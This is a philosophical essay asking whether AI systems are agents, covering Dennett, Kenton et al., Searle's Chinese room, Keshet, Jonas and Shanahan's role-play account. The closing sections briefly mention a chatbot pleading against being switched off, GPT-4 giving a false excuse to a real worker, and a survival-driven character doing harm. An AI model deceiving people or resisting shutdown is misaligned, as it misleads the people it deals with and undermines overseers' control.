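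The stance does not work on everything. *Understanding Artificial Agency*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, gives the example of a pocket calculator. We could say that it wants to get its sums right, but this does not help us predict what it will do, because the calculator does not keep seeking or defending any state.

Many people find Dennett's definition too generous because it seems to make agency depend on the observer. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) argues that the success of the intentional stance is evidence that a system really is an agent, rather than what makes it one. He compares this to the way the success of explanations involving gravity is evidence of gravity. On this view, an observer can be wrong about whether something is an agent.

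The stance also requires some idea of what the system wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes this point by comparing language models with animals. We can safely assume that a dog wants food, so we can infer from its behavior whether it believes food is nearby. Researchers still dispute what drives a language model has, if any. We can also check a dog's barking against where it runs, but when a model only converses, it is hard to distinguish what it does from what it says.

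### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The paper uses the example of a rock that is the right size to block a pipe to show why it isn't enough to look at what a thing achieves. The rock stops the water, but it isn't an agent because it would not change to fit a wider pipe. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does meet the definition, since it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

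Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent and on the left with a probability of 10 per cent. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

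(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70,

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. So it should head right.

Now suppose somebody changes the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. Its best chance of reaching the cheese is now to head left, away from it. A mouse that learns this from repeated trials and starts walking left is responding to the consequences of its choice. A clockwork mouse would keep running right whatever the consequences, although nobody could have told the two apart on the original ice.

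The test can also separate ends from means. Suppose experimenters start handing out the cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse lands. A mouse that was after cheese will stop adjusting to changes in the ice, but one that liked the right-hand square for itself will keep adjusting. Kenton and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm that uses the results of such experiments to identify which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions are for.

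Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat as an agent, because it doesn't adapt. If an electrician rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, because the training adapts to a changed world but the finished program usually doesn't. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. They also admit that the answer depends on which variables the modeller includes.

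### Beliefs, desires and reasons

Most philosophers of action require more of an agent than adaptation. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) traces the modern debate to Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that an action is intentional if the agent can answer the question "Why?", in a particular sense, by giving reasons. Donald Davidson added that the reasons must cause the action. He took a reason to be a favourable attitude towards some result, together with a belief that the action will bring it about. A woman who opens a window because she wants fresh air and believes this will let some in has acted. If she accidentally knocks it open with her elbow, she gets the same fresh air but hasn't acted in this sense.

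On Davidson's account, whether a machine can act depends on what beliefs and desires are. On List's minimal definitions, a belief is a representation of how things are, and a desire is a representation of how they are to be, or a ranking of possible outcomes. A chess program arguably has both, since it stores where the pieces are and scores the positions it might reach.

Language models are harder to classify. A model may contradict itself when someone rewords the question, which suggests that it has no settled opinion. Critics add that it only produces text that is statistically likely to follow the prompt. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, whom List cites, reply that an accurate picture of the world may be very useful for predicting text, so training could produce something like beliefs as a by-product. They call whether it has done so "largely an empirical matter". Some evidence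 that it has comes from Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that models represent places and dates in a way that holds up when the wording of the prompt changes. They also found single artificial neurons that encode coordinates in space or time.

This evidence supports beliefs better than desires, because a system can have a map without wanting to go anywhere. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further and argues that, on a wide range of theories, language-model agents can have both. It concedes that people who think beliefs require an inner organisation like ours may deny that a machine built so differently has them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, by contrast, argues that there is no strong evidence that models have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. It adds that even if a model's words refer to things because its internal states match up with the world, this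 does not show that the model means anything by them.

### Staying alive and taking the blame

Some researchers who study the biology of mind think agency begins with self-maintenance. In the version that Fourie calls the most widely used, an agent must meet three conditions. It must distinguish itself from its surroundings, so that its boundary doesn't depend on where an observer draws it. It must have norms that follow from the conditions of its own existence, so that things can go well or badly for it. And it must actively regulate its exchanges with the world.

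A bacterium satisfies all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, it will die without food whatever anyone thinks, and it can swim towards sugar. A thermostat set to 20 degrees also has a norm, but its owner chose it, and nothing happens to the thermostat if the room freezes. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros applied the conditions to large language models and concluded that they are not agents.

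Moral agency is the most demanding kind, because a moral agent can be responsible for what it does. People often treat free will as a condition of responsibility, and List thinks free will requires three things: acting on beliefs and desires, having more than one option, and controlling which option one takes. Someone who plans a crime has all three, while a sleepwalker who injures somebody does not. List argues that an AI system could in principle have all three, but does not claim that any system does now. Fourie thinks the requirements for moral agency are so strict that no AI technology is likely to meet them.

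### The six cases

| Account | Thermostat | Chess program | Bacterium | Chatbot, one question | Language-model agent | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose under feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| Intentional stance | Barely | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Causal test | Only with its designers | Depends on its design | Mostly through evolution | If told of the change | Probably | Yes |
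| Beliefs and desires | No | Disputed | No | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Self-maintenance | No | No | Yes | No | No | Doubtful |
| Moral agency | No | No | No | No | Unlikely | Disputed |

Few of these verdicts come directly from the people who proposed the accounts, and several could be decided differently. The thermostat barely passes Dennett's test because describing what it wants lets us predict only that the heating will come on when the room is cold, which we can predict just as well from the wiring diagram.

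The bacterium does worse on the causal test than one might expect. If sugar became poisonous overnight, a single bacterium would probably keep swimming towards it, much as the thermostat keeps cooling a cold room. Over many generations, though, natural selection would favour bacteria that avoided sugar. If Kenton and colleagues take into account the designers' ability to change the thermostat, it seems fair to take into account how natural selection would change the bacteria.

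A chess program that has only memorised good moves would fail the same test, because it would keep playing them after the rules changed. A program that searches ahead might play equally well under the original rules, but it could adapt once it had the new ones.

Whether the chatbot counts as an agent depends largely on what counts as its action. It writes each word in view of the words before it, but gets no signal from the world about whether the answer is working. Rosenblueth and colleagues similarly described a snake's strike, which nothing the frog does can correct once it has started. The chatbot can still respond to consequences if someone describes them. If a user says that a six-year-old will read the answer, the chatbot will usually write a simpler one. This looks like the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues require of an agent, and they note that ordinary language is an easy way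 to tell a person about such a change in consequences. But within a single answer, the chatbot can't learn of the change unless someone tells it.

A language-model agent can often detect when its actions have a different effect, because it gets the result of each step. If a command stops working, or starts doing something else, it can try another. Its connections stay fixed, as in the finished programs that Kenton and colleagues exclude, but its behaviour can change within the task. It therefore probably meets their definition, though a system that kept repeating a failing command would not. We can only learn how deployed systems behave by observing them.

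A company is an unusual case because its parts are themselves agents. The philosopher Peter French argued that a company's organisation chart and decision rules combine what its people want into a decision that belongs to the company. Manuel Velasquez replied that every corporate act starts with a person, because only people have the conscious minds that intentions require, and that we attribute intentions to companies only in an "as-if" sense. Christian List and Philip Pettit side with French, arguing that social scientists could not make sense of what firms and states do without treating them as agents with goals.

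The same disagreement comes up over machines. If an AI system is not an agent because it has no conscious mind, then neither is Microsoft, as Velasquez would agree. Anyone who accepts that Microsoft wants to sell more software therefore needs another reason to object to saying that a chess program wants to win.

The claim that machines are not agents is false if an agent is anything that steers by feedback or whose behavior we can predict well using the intentional stance, since even a chess program qualifies. The claim is plausible if an agent has to maintain itself or be able to take the blame, and people who hold those views can say what today's machines lack. If an agent needs beliefs and desires, the claim is disputed, because philosophers disagree about whether machines have them. Under the causal test, some machines are agents and others are not.

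Accounts on which a thermostat has a purpose are right that it does something a rock doesn't. A critic might object that they set the bar for agency too low to be useful, and it's true that nobody should be alarmed to hear that AI is an agent in a sense that also covers thermostats. That is a reason to ask how much agency a system has, and of what sort.

### Intelligence, autonomy and consciousness

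Agency and intelligence can each occur with very little of the other, though people often treat them as the same thing. Dung counts all living things as minimal agents, including bacteria, which do not seem to be intelligent or sentient. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world from observations but never act to please people or to further an ideal. If it worked, it would be very intelligent but have hardly any agency.

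*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) says that tests of AI agents tend to mix up a system's skill with its ability to stay on task. Most of these tests count completed tasks, so a system that lacks the skill gets the same score as one that has the skill but drifts off the task.

Dung uses "autonomy" to mean the ability to function without anyone else intervening. A robot that picked its movements at random could be highly autonomous without pursuing any goal. Dung therefore treats some goal-directedness as necessary for being an agent, and holds that agents can be more or less autonomous.

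Dung also leaves consciousness out of his definition. He can therefore describe a system that has every kind of agency to the full but feels nothing, although he thinks it is an open question whether such a system could exist. John Searle would say it could not, because he thinks real motives require consciousness. Dung separates agency and consciousness for a practical reason. Researchers have great trouble establishing what is conscious, and if agency depended on consciousness, they would have as much trouble establishing what is an agent.

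### Profiles instead of verdicts

Dung gives each system a profile with five dimensions. Goal-directedness is seeking or maintaining some state in many different situations. Autonomy, at minimum, is starting to act without being prompted. Efficacy is the power to affect the world without anyone's help. Planning requires having learned that one thing is useful for getting another later. Intentionality, the hardest to achieve, is acting for reasons. Dung suggests that this requires beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons and revise them.

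Dung places some of the six cases himself, and his definitions suggest where to put the others. Each entry shows whether a case reaches the minimum on a dimension.

| Case | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chess program that learned by playing | Yes | Barely | Only on the board | Yes | Unlikely |
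| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chatbot, one question | Yes | No | No | Barely | Disputed |
| Language-model agent | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

The thermostat and the bacterium have the same profile, which anyone who thinks that life makes the difference will dispute. Dung does allow for degrees of agency above the minimum, though, and a bacterium copes with a wider range of situations than a thermostat. The language-model agent's profile resembles the company's more than the chatbot's, even though the same model may run both the agent and the chatbot. The agent and the chatbot both wait for a prompt, but the agent can then carry on for hours, while the chatbot stops at the end of its answer.

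Dung says that one system has more agency than another only if it is ahead on some dimensions and behind on none. By that rule, a language-model agent has more agency than a chatbot. The rule may not be able to rank a chatbot against a bacterium, because the bacterium is ahead on autonomy and efficacy, and the chatbot may be ahead on planning.

Boddy and Joseph propose measuring agency in language-model agents along three dimensions so that regulators can limit it. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system sticks to its own preferences and ways of making decisions, regardless of what the task calls for. Independent operation is how far it gets without human supervision, by making reasonable assumptions instead of asking. Goal persistence is how hard it keeps trying to reach its goal when its first approach fails, by changing its methods but not its aim. Goal persistence is very close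 to minimal agency, and it matters most to someone who fears an indifferent machine.

Boddy and Joseph propose looking for these traits inside the model. Earlier researchers had trained probes, simple formulas that estimate a property from the model's internal numbers, to detect what a chatbot assumed about its user's age, gender, education and wealth. These researchers could also change the assumption by pushing the internal numbers in the direction a probe had found. Boddy and Joseph would do the same for agency, with a slider from −1 to 1 for each trait. An agent that helped run a power grid might then get a low setting for rigidity and independence and a high one for persistence, so that it kept working but deferred to people.

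This is still a proposal. Boddy and Joseph have not shown that the probes can find any of the three traits, and they say the approach needs testing. The method also wouldn't help with most of the six cases. A thermostat, for example, has no internal numbers to probe. It would score oddly anyway, because it is perfectly rigid and never needs supervision but can't work out that closing the window would help.

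Fourie classifies agents by the kind of agency they have, not the degree. An agent may be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. He calls three conventional, three contested and two controversial. A company is a conventional example of a collective, legal, non-human agent because it can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Whether it is also a moral agent is contested. A language-model agent could only be an individual, non-human agent, and Fourie considers that controversial for both legal and moral agency.

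The distinction between legal and moral agency matters because legal agency requires much less. A newborn is a legal person with rights but can't sign a contract. A company can sign one, though philosophers still disagree about whether it has intentions. Legislators could therefore make some AI systems legal agents even if Searle is right that the machines have no motives. Doing so would settle who pays for the damage without showing what happens inside the machine.

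## The arguments that machines lack agency

People who deny that machines can be agents usually point to something they think machines lack. John Searle thought that machines lack consciousness. Others say that machines mean nothing by their words, that they have no life to sustain, or that they only play characters. These arguments rule out different kinds of agency, and some apply only to today's machines.

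### The man in the room

In the late 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, even though this isn't in the story, because its programmers had given it a description of what normally happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

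Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, replied by imagining that he did the program's work himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People pass him sheets of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for choosing which shapes to hand back based on the shapes he receives. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and the shapes he hands back are the answers. If the rules are good enough, nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. The people outside also send him stories and questions in English. He answers equally well in both languages, but he understands only the English stories.

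If we add what Searle wrote about motives in 2014, the whole argument runs roughly like this:

1. A computer program works on symbols only by their shapes.
2. The shapes of symbols are not enough to give anyone their meaning, as the man in the room shows.
3. So running a program is not enough to give a computer thoughts about anything, and that includes desires.
4. A real motive has to be conscious, and running a program is not enough for consciousness either.
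5. So no computer has a real motive merely because of the program it runs.

Searle's Chinese room supports the premise about meaning much better than the premise about consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that the 1980 argument does not directly support Searle's later shift from understanding to consciousness. In 1979 he had said that only beings capable of conscious states can have thoughts about things, but also that he did not know how to prove it. Someone who rejects that link between consciousness and thought could believe that a program gives a computer understanding without experience. They could also believe that a sophisticated robot might have the desires of a dog but no grasp of language.

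Most critics attack the step from the man to the machine. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the sheets and his scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

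The philosopher David Cole found a gap in this answer. Suppose somebody asks the room in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The rules will produce an answer, but it won't give Searle's height or breakfast, because his beliefs and memories play no part in it. So if anyone understands the questions, it is somebody other than Searle, even when all the work happens inside his head. His ignorance of Chinese therefore doesn't show that nobody there understands it.

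Searle could fairly reply that Cole has given no reason to believe this other person exists. The only evidence is that the room gives the right answers, and the two sides disagree about whether that is enough. Searle added that if it were, we might have to say that the stomach understands too, since it can also be described as processing information. The room therefore shows that good answers alone don't settle whether a program understands, but it doesn't prove, as Searle wanted, that no program could.

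Functionalists have a reason beyond a machine's answers to believe it can understand. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, just as a doorstop is whatever holds a door open. On this view, wanting a hamburger means being in a state that hunger tends to cause and that tends to make one order a hamburger, and it doesn't matter whether neurons or transistors play that role. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied Searle's reasoning by arguing that recipes are only symbols, symbols are not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats the parody. Chalmers's point is that running a program, like baking, is a physical process with physical effects.

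Searle argued against functionalism by imagining a man who opens and closes the valves on a huge set of water pipes. The man follows a program that copies the firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons, and the right answers come out at the end. Searle thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese, and concluded that the brain's own causal powers must matter. But he did not say precisely which powers, and intuitions about pipes may be a poor guide to what can understand. Steven Pinker cites a science-fiction story in which aliens can't believe that humans think once they discover that our heads are full of meat.

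Language models have made Searle's Chinese room thought experiment less fanciful but no easier to judge. In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed it because a program able to pass for a Chinese speaker was close to science fiction. In 2024, according to the encyclopedia, ChatGPT answered that it understood English words, then minutes later answered that Searle's argument applied to it and that it didn't truly understand meaning. Its training text presumably contains both opinions, so neither answer is strong evidence of whether it understands.

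If Searle's argument works, digital computers, however powerful, can't have moral agency or any other agency that requires beliefs and desires. They could still be agents under definitions based on feedback, prediction or adaptation. The argument doesn't rule out thought in every possible machine. Searle said that a machine can obviously think, since brains are machines, and that people might one day build an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain.

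His conclusion is also only that a program is not enough. Concluding that a computer has no motivation requires the further claim that the chips running the program don't produce consciousness in some other way. Levine supports this claim by arguing that nobody would know how to build consciousness, because nobody understands how nature produces it, and that a computer has no more desires than the table under it. He also objects to the view that consciousness emerges from complex processing, since a mouse is conscious and his MacBook Air isn't. That is a fair challenge, though a mouse's brain is itself complex, with some 70 million neurons. And if nobody knows how consciousness arises, Levine can say that a conscious computer is unlikely, but not that it is impossible.

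### Symbols in the eye of the beholder

In 1990 Searle came up with what he considered a deeper objection. He had used the room to argue that a machine's symbols have no meaning for the machine. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity (1996)*, a critique of the new argument, explains that it is about whether the machine contains any symbols in the first place. In outline, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, reasoned as follows:

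1. To compute is to manipulate symbols, such as 0s and 1s.
2. Nothing in the physics of an object makes any of its states a 0 or a 1, because somebody has to treat it as one.
3. So an object computes only relative to an observer.
4. Whether a creature has a mind does not depend on an observer.
5. So having a mind cannot consist in computing.

Searle compared computers with carburettors. A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody can make one out of pigeons. But according to Searle, people who think the brain is a computer say that someone could make a computer out of trained pigeons, or cats, mice and cheese, because it only needs states that people can count as 0s and 1s. He concluded that by this standard almost anything is a computer. Even the wall behind him would be running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules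 matches the structure of the program.

The usual objection is that the wall is not running WordStar. If someone presses a different key, a computer running WordStar shows a different letter, while the wall's molecules carry on as before. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton? (Chalmers, 1996)* makes this kind of point against the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had argued that every ordinary physical system carries out every simple computation. Chalmers holds that a system carries out a computation only if its parts have the right causal structure, which includes what the system would have done in other circumstances.

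Searle had already granted that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. He insisted that this would not help, because even in a real computer a voltage counts as a 1 only because people treat it as one. But many real things are missing from the vocabulary of physics. Physics does not define kidneys, for example, yet they filter blood whether or not anyone is watching. As the philosopher Georges Rey objected, Searle moves too quickly from "physics does not define it" to "it depends on an observer".

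Luciano Floridi, the author of the other book in Searle's review of 2014, raised a related objection in an exchange of letters in the New York Review of Books. He said that many things are neither purely in the object nor purely in the observer. Whether something is food depends on the stuff and on the animal that eats it, but sand never counts as food, whatever anyone says. Floridi thought that information was like this too. Searle replied that all information depends on conscious minds, because it exists either in conscious thought or, derivatively, in things such as books, computers and temperature gauges. (Floridi was not defending machine minds. He wrote in the same letter that digital systems cannot think or know.)

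Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, sides with Searle and denies that what a system would have done can matter in the way Chalmers needs. This view has some appeal for conscious experience, because it seems odd to say that a man's toothache depends on what his brain would have done if he had bitten into an apple. Agency is different, because whether an animal is looking for food has a lot to do with what it would do if somebody moved the food. So the reply to Searle may be stronger for agency than for consciousness.

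A blogger at New Savanna (2017) dismissed the whole argument as a semantic quibble, writing that if people could build intelligence out of circuits, it would not matter what we called it, since the machine would now be arguing the point with us. This dismissal is too quick, because Searle would say that the machine was only producing the sounds of an argument. But even if Searle is right that a thing computes only because we interpret it that way, the currents in a guided missile still move its fins. His argument therefore denies machines the same agency as the Chinese room does. It applies to any machine, whatever its design, that is supposed to have a mind because of what it computes.

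### Sampling and choosing

Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, applies Searle's ideas to language models and is mainly interested in responsibility. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives an argument that runs, slightly shortened:

1. Only an agent that makes commitments can be morally responsible.
2. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.
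3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own.
5. So nobody should hold language models morally responsible.

Intentionality, in this technical sense, means being about something. A woman who sees a dog in a yard has a thought about the dog, and the thought means something to her. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. According to Keshet, a thermometer that reads 22°C when the room is colder is broken rather than mistaken. Its reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, so he calls its intentionality derived. He makes a similar contrast for commitments. We can blame a man who deliberately deceives someone, because he has committed himself to the deception, but we wouldn't blame him for harm he caused during an epileptic seizure.

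The title of the paper refers to how a model picks its words. If somebody asks a chatbot when it will finish a report, the model might continue "I will finish it on" with "Friday" at a probability of 60 per cent, "Monday" at 30 per cent and "Sunday" at 10 per cent. The software draws one word at random according to these probabilities, so the answer is Monday about three times in ten. Developers can change the odds with a setting called temperature, which makes each probability *p* proportional to *p* to the power of 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature. At a temperature of 2, the chances become about 47, 33 and 19 per cent, which makes the answer less predictable. Developers can also limit the draw to the two most likely words, which rules out Sunday, or set the software to always choose the most likely word, which makes the answer Friday every time.

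Keshet says that none of this amounts to choosing. A random draw makes the output hard to predict, but it does not make the chatbot the author of a promise. He thinks the same is true of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps and may compare several candidate answers. They produce an answer because it is likely, is consistent with the others, or scores well on an external measure, not because they recognise a reason as a reason.

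Keshet is surely right that randomness is not free will. This rebuts a bad argument for machine choice, but it is not an argument against machine choice. A model that always picks the most likely word uses no randomness, and Keshet would not call it any freer. He also says that free will doesn't depend on whether the laws of nature determine what we do. His case therefore depends on the claims that a model's words have only derived meaning and that the model does not own them.

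Daniel Dennett rejected the distinction that the first of these claims depends on, holding that all intentionality is derived, including ours. In one of his thought experiments, a person who wants to live until the twenty-fifth century hibernates inside a robot. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and deal with rival robots for hundreds of years, so its designer has to let it make its own plans. Searle would say that the robot's goals are merely derived from the sleeper's. But biologists can describe people similarly, as survival machines that natural selection built to carry genes. Dennett argued that if the robot's purposes are derived, then so are ours, and if ours are real despite their origin, then the robot's could be too.

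Keshet's reply to Dennett addresses only the intentional stance. Keshet says that treating a system as if it had beliefs is a way of predicting it, and doesn't show that the beliefs mean anything to the system. This is a good answer to someone who infers real beliefs from successful predictions, but not to someone who thinks that human beliefs have no further meaning behind them either. Keshet could say that we know from our own case that our thoughts mean something to us. Dennett would regard that as the mistake of trusting the first-person point of view, and neither could easily persuade the other.

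Other philosophers agree with Keshet that some intentionality is intrinsic but would disagree about what has it. On causal theories, a state inside a machine could be about something in the world without anyone interpreting it. In the same way, a photograph is of Alan Turing if he was the man in front of the camera, even if everyone takes it for somebody else. Fred Dretske, whose version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, thought that whether a state has the right connection to the world depends on its history. He agreed with Searle that adding machines don't really add. But he also thought that learning can produce states with real content, so his view seems to allow that a machine could have such states if it acquired them by learning, as language models do.

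Keshet would probably answer that language models have learned only from text, so their symbols connect to other symbols and never to the world. He admits that newer models also take in images and sound, but says text still dominates and the models often describe things that aren't there. This is a criticism of how well today's models work, which engineers may be able to improve.

Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. He says that developers train a model to predict the next word of human text and use sampling only afterwards. This is true of pre-training, but in post-training developers commonly reward or penalise outputs that the model itself has sampled, so what it samples affects what it becomes. This makes the model less of a passive copy of other people's sentences than Keshet suggests, though it does not show that the model owns its answers.

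Keshet's claim about ownership is harder to dispute. As he says, a model may insist in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding. People do this too, but their friends remember and hold them to it. A chatbot with no memory from one conversation to the next can't answer for what it said yesterday. Within a single conversation, though, it can often notice a contradiction and correct itself, and an agent with stored notes can do so over a longer period. Keshet would call this a simulation of commitment, and it isn't clear what behaviour, if any, would change his mind.

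Keshet argues that machines lack moral agency. One of his premises is that they also lack beliefs and desires in any full sense, but even if that premise is false, he could still be right that we should blame the people who build and use a model rather than the model itself. He limits the argument to systems that learn by predicting the next item in a sequence and produce their output by sampling. It might not apply to machines of other designs, although the parts he takes from Searle would apply to any program.

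### Something to lose

In "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas replied to the paper in which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had called a homing torpedo purposeful. Jonas thought that they had confused serving a purpose with having one. The torpedo serves the navy's purpose, but it makes no difference to the torpedo whether it hits the ship. Feedback connects an animal's sense organs to its limbs, as it connects the torpedo's sensors to its rudder, but the animal also needs to keep taking in food to continue existing. Without that need, it would have no reason to chase anything.

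Biologists and philosophers have since developed the idea into an argument about AI:

1. A system has a goal of its own only if things can go well or badly for it.
2. Things can go well or badly for a system only if it has to keep itself in being by its own activity.
3. Machines do not keep themselves in being, since people build them, power them and tell them what to achieve.
4. So machines have no goals of their own.

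Rafiee and Sutton (2026) add in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* that the need to stay alive, which gives an organism its own standard of success and failure, also determines what it notices. Any two things are alike in countless ways, and an animal picks out the similarities that matter for its survival.

Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros, who hold that an agent must have norms of its own, examined language models in detail in "Transforming Agency" (2025). They found that a model's activity neither produces the model nor directly affects it. The model doesn't generate its own goals, and it is only partly the source of its exchanges with the world, since it normally runs only when prompted. They compare ChatGPT to a library that talks. The biologist Johannes Jaeger reaches a similar view by comparing organisms with algorithms. An organism manufactures itself and can therefore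 set its own goals, but someone else supplies an algorithm's goal and surroundings. Jaeger also argues that organisms live in a large world where most problems are badly defined, whereas an algorithm operates in a small one where someone has defined the problem in advance.

Reinforcement learning is a good test of this argument because it separates two things that the argument treats as one. Rafiee and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour, and whether the standard of success comes from the system itself. They say the answer to both is no for supervised learning, where a program learns from examples that people have labelled, and for large language models, which they say cannot judge their own outputs without an outside signal.

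A reinforcement learner does judge itself to some extent. It keeps an estimate of how much reward it can expect from its present situation, and after each step it corrects that estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (reward + estimate for the next situation − old estimate),

where *a* is a number that sets how fast it learns. (This version leaves out a factor that makes later rewards count for less.) Suppose that a program playing a game expects 10 points from its present position. It makes a move that earns nothing and takes it to a position from which it expects only 6. The result is 4 points worse than it expected. If *a* is 0.5, it lowers its estimate for the first position from 10 to 8, and it will be less inclined to go there again. Nobody told the program that the move was bad.

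The goal still comes from outside, because someone decided what would earn points, but the program pursues it flexibly and may find methods that its designers never thought of. Rafiee and Sutton say that reinforcement learning resembles the way organisms learn but is not equivalent to it, and they think that important elements are still missing or weakly developed. That seems right, but it means that the third premise is partly about a matter of degree, and that a machine can have much of what Jonas found missing in the torpedo without being alive.

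Relying on an outside signal may also not be much of a failing. A carpenter learns that he fixed a shelf badly when it falls down. A language-model agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message learns of its failure in a similar way. Rafiee and Sutton themselves say that real understanding requires intervening in the world. Their example is a system that has learned to predict the sequence of traffic lights but has nothing to fall back on when the lights break. An agent with tools can at least try to intervene when something goes wrong.

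The objection that machines' goals come from outside them arguably applies to humans too. People enjoy sugar and love their children largely because ancestors with such preferences left more descendants. If a goal put there by an earlier process doesn't count as one's own, then people have hardly any goals of their own.

Defenders of the argument from life have two replies. One is that natural selection has no intentions, so it cannot give a creature a goal the way an engineer gives one to a machine. This is true, but it is hard to see why it should matter to the creature, since a mouse designed by an engineer would be just as hungry. The better reply is that the origin of a goal is irrelevant. Food matters to a hungry mouse because the mouse will die if it doesn't eat, whereas nothing comparable happens to a chess program when it loses.

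That reply saves the argument but changes it. Critics of AI can no longer say that machines lack goals because people set them, and must rely entirely on the claim that only something with its own existence at stake can want anything. Humans don't easily fit this claim. A hunger striker wants a political change enough to starve for it, and some parents would die for their children. Jonas's followers can answer that only a creature with needs could sacrifice them, and that such goals grow out of a life that began with hunger. That may be true, but if goals can work against survival, it is unclear why they must begin with it. The answer explains how life can give rise to goals but doesn't show that nothing else could.

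Agency in this sense requires self-maintenance, so today's AI systems clearly lack it. But someone who defines agency by feedback or adaptation can accept everything Jonas says about metabolism and still call a torpedo or a game-playing program a modest kind of agent.

Which machines the argument covers depends on who is making it. Barandiaran and Almendros's conclusion is about language models. Jaeger thinks true agency is extremely unlikely in anything built on current, algorithmic lines. Neither view rules out agency in an artificial cell that builds and repairs itself. A robot that had to find its own electricity or lose its memory would fall between a language model and such a cell. It would have something to lose, but Jonas could say that it is still not alive, because its body would stay unchanged with a flat battery, while an animal that stops metabolising falls apart.

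### Playing a part

The last argument applies especially to chatbots that talk about what they want. "Role play with large language models" (2023), by Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, sets out the idea behind it. A language model has learned from writing in the voices of a vast number of people, real and fictional, and can continue a text in almost any of those voices. Developers turn the model into a chatbot by training it further and giving it a text that introduces a helpful assistant. The model then produces what such an assistant would probably say next. If the conversation turns to switching the assistant off, the model may draw on the many stories in which a machine pleads for its life.

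Shanahan and his co-authors use the game of twenty questions to show how a chatbot differs from a person. A person picks an object, say a teapot, and answers every question with it in mind. A chatbot can give consistent answers without having picked anything, and if the user gives up, it names an object that fits those answers. If the user then asks it to regenerate that last reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. The researchers think of the chatbot's character in the same way. At any point in a conversation it could be playing any of a range of characters, and each new sentence narrows the range.

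As an argument against machine agency, this could run:

1. When a chatbot says that it wants something, it is producing what a character would say.
2. The same model can play characters with incompatible wants, and has not settled on any of them underneath.
3. A performer does not have the wants of a character merely by playing it.
4. So a chatbot's talk of wants is no evidence that the model wants anything.

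The conclusion is modest and probably right. An actress who plays Lady Macbeth does not want the king dead. Shanahan and his colleagues go further and reject the idea that a chatbot is a scheming actor who plays characters for its own purposes. They think there is no true voice behind the roles. The comparison with an actress is therefore misleading in one respect, because she has wants of her own outside the play and they see no reason to think the model does.

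Even if Shanahan and his co-authors are right that a chatbot merely plays characters, a character with tools still acts. Melanie Mitchell made this point about systems with access to a bank account. Such a system can move real money while it plays a miser or a thief, unlike an actress who signs a cheque on stage. GPT-4 may only have been playing "Mary Brown" when it gave bad eyesight as an excuse, but it was answering a real worker's question. Shanahan and his co-authors accept this, and warn that a chatbot playing a character with an instinct for survival could do real harm if it had the means.

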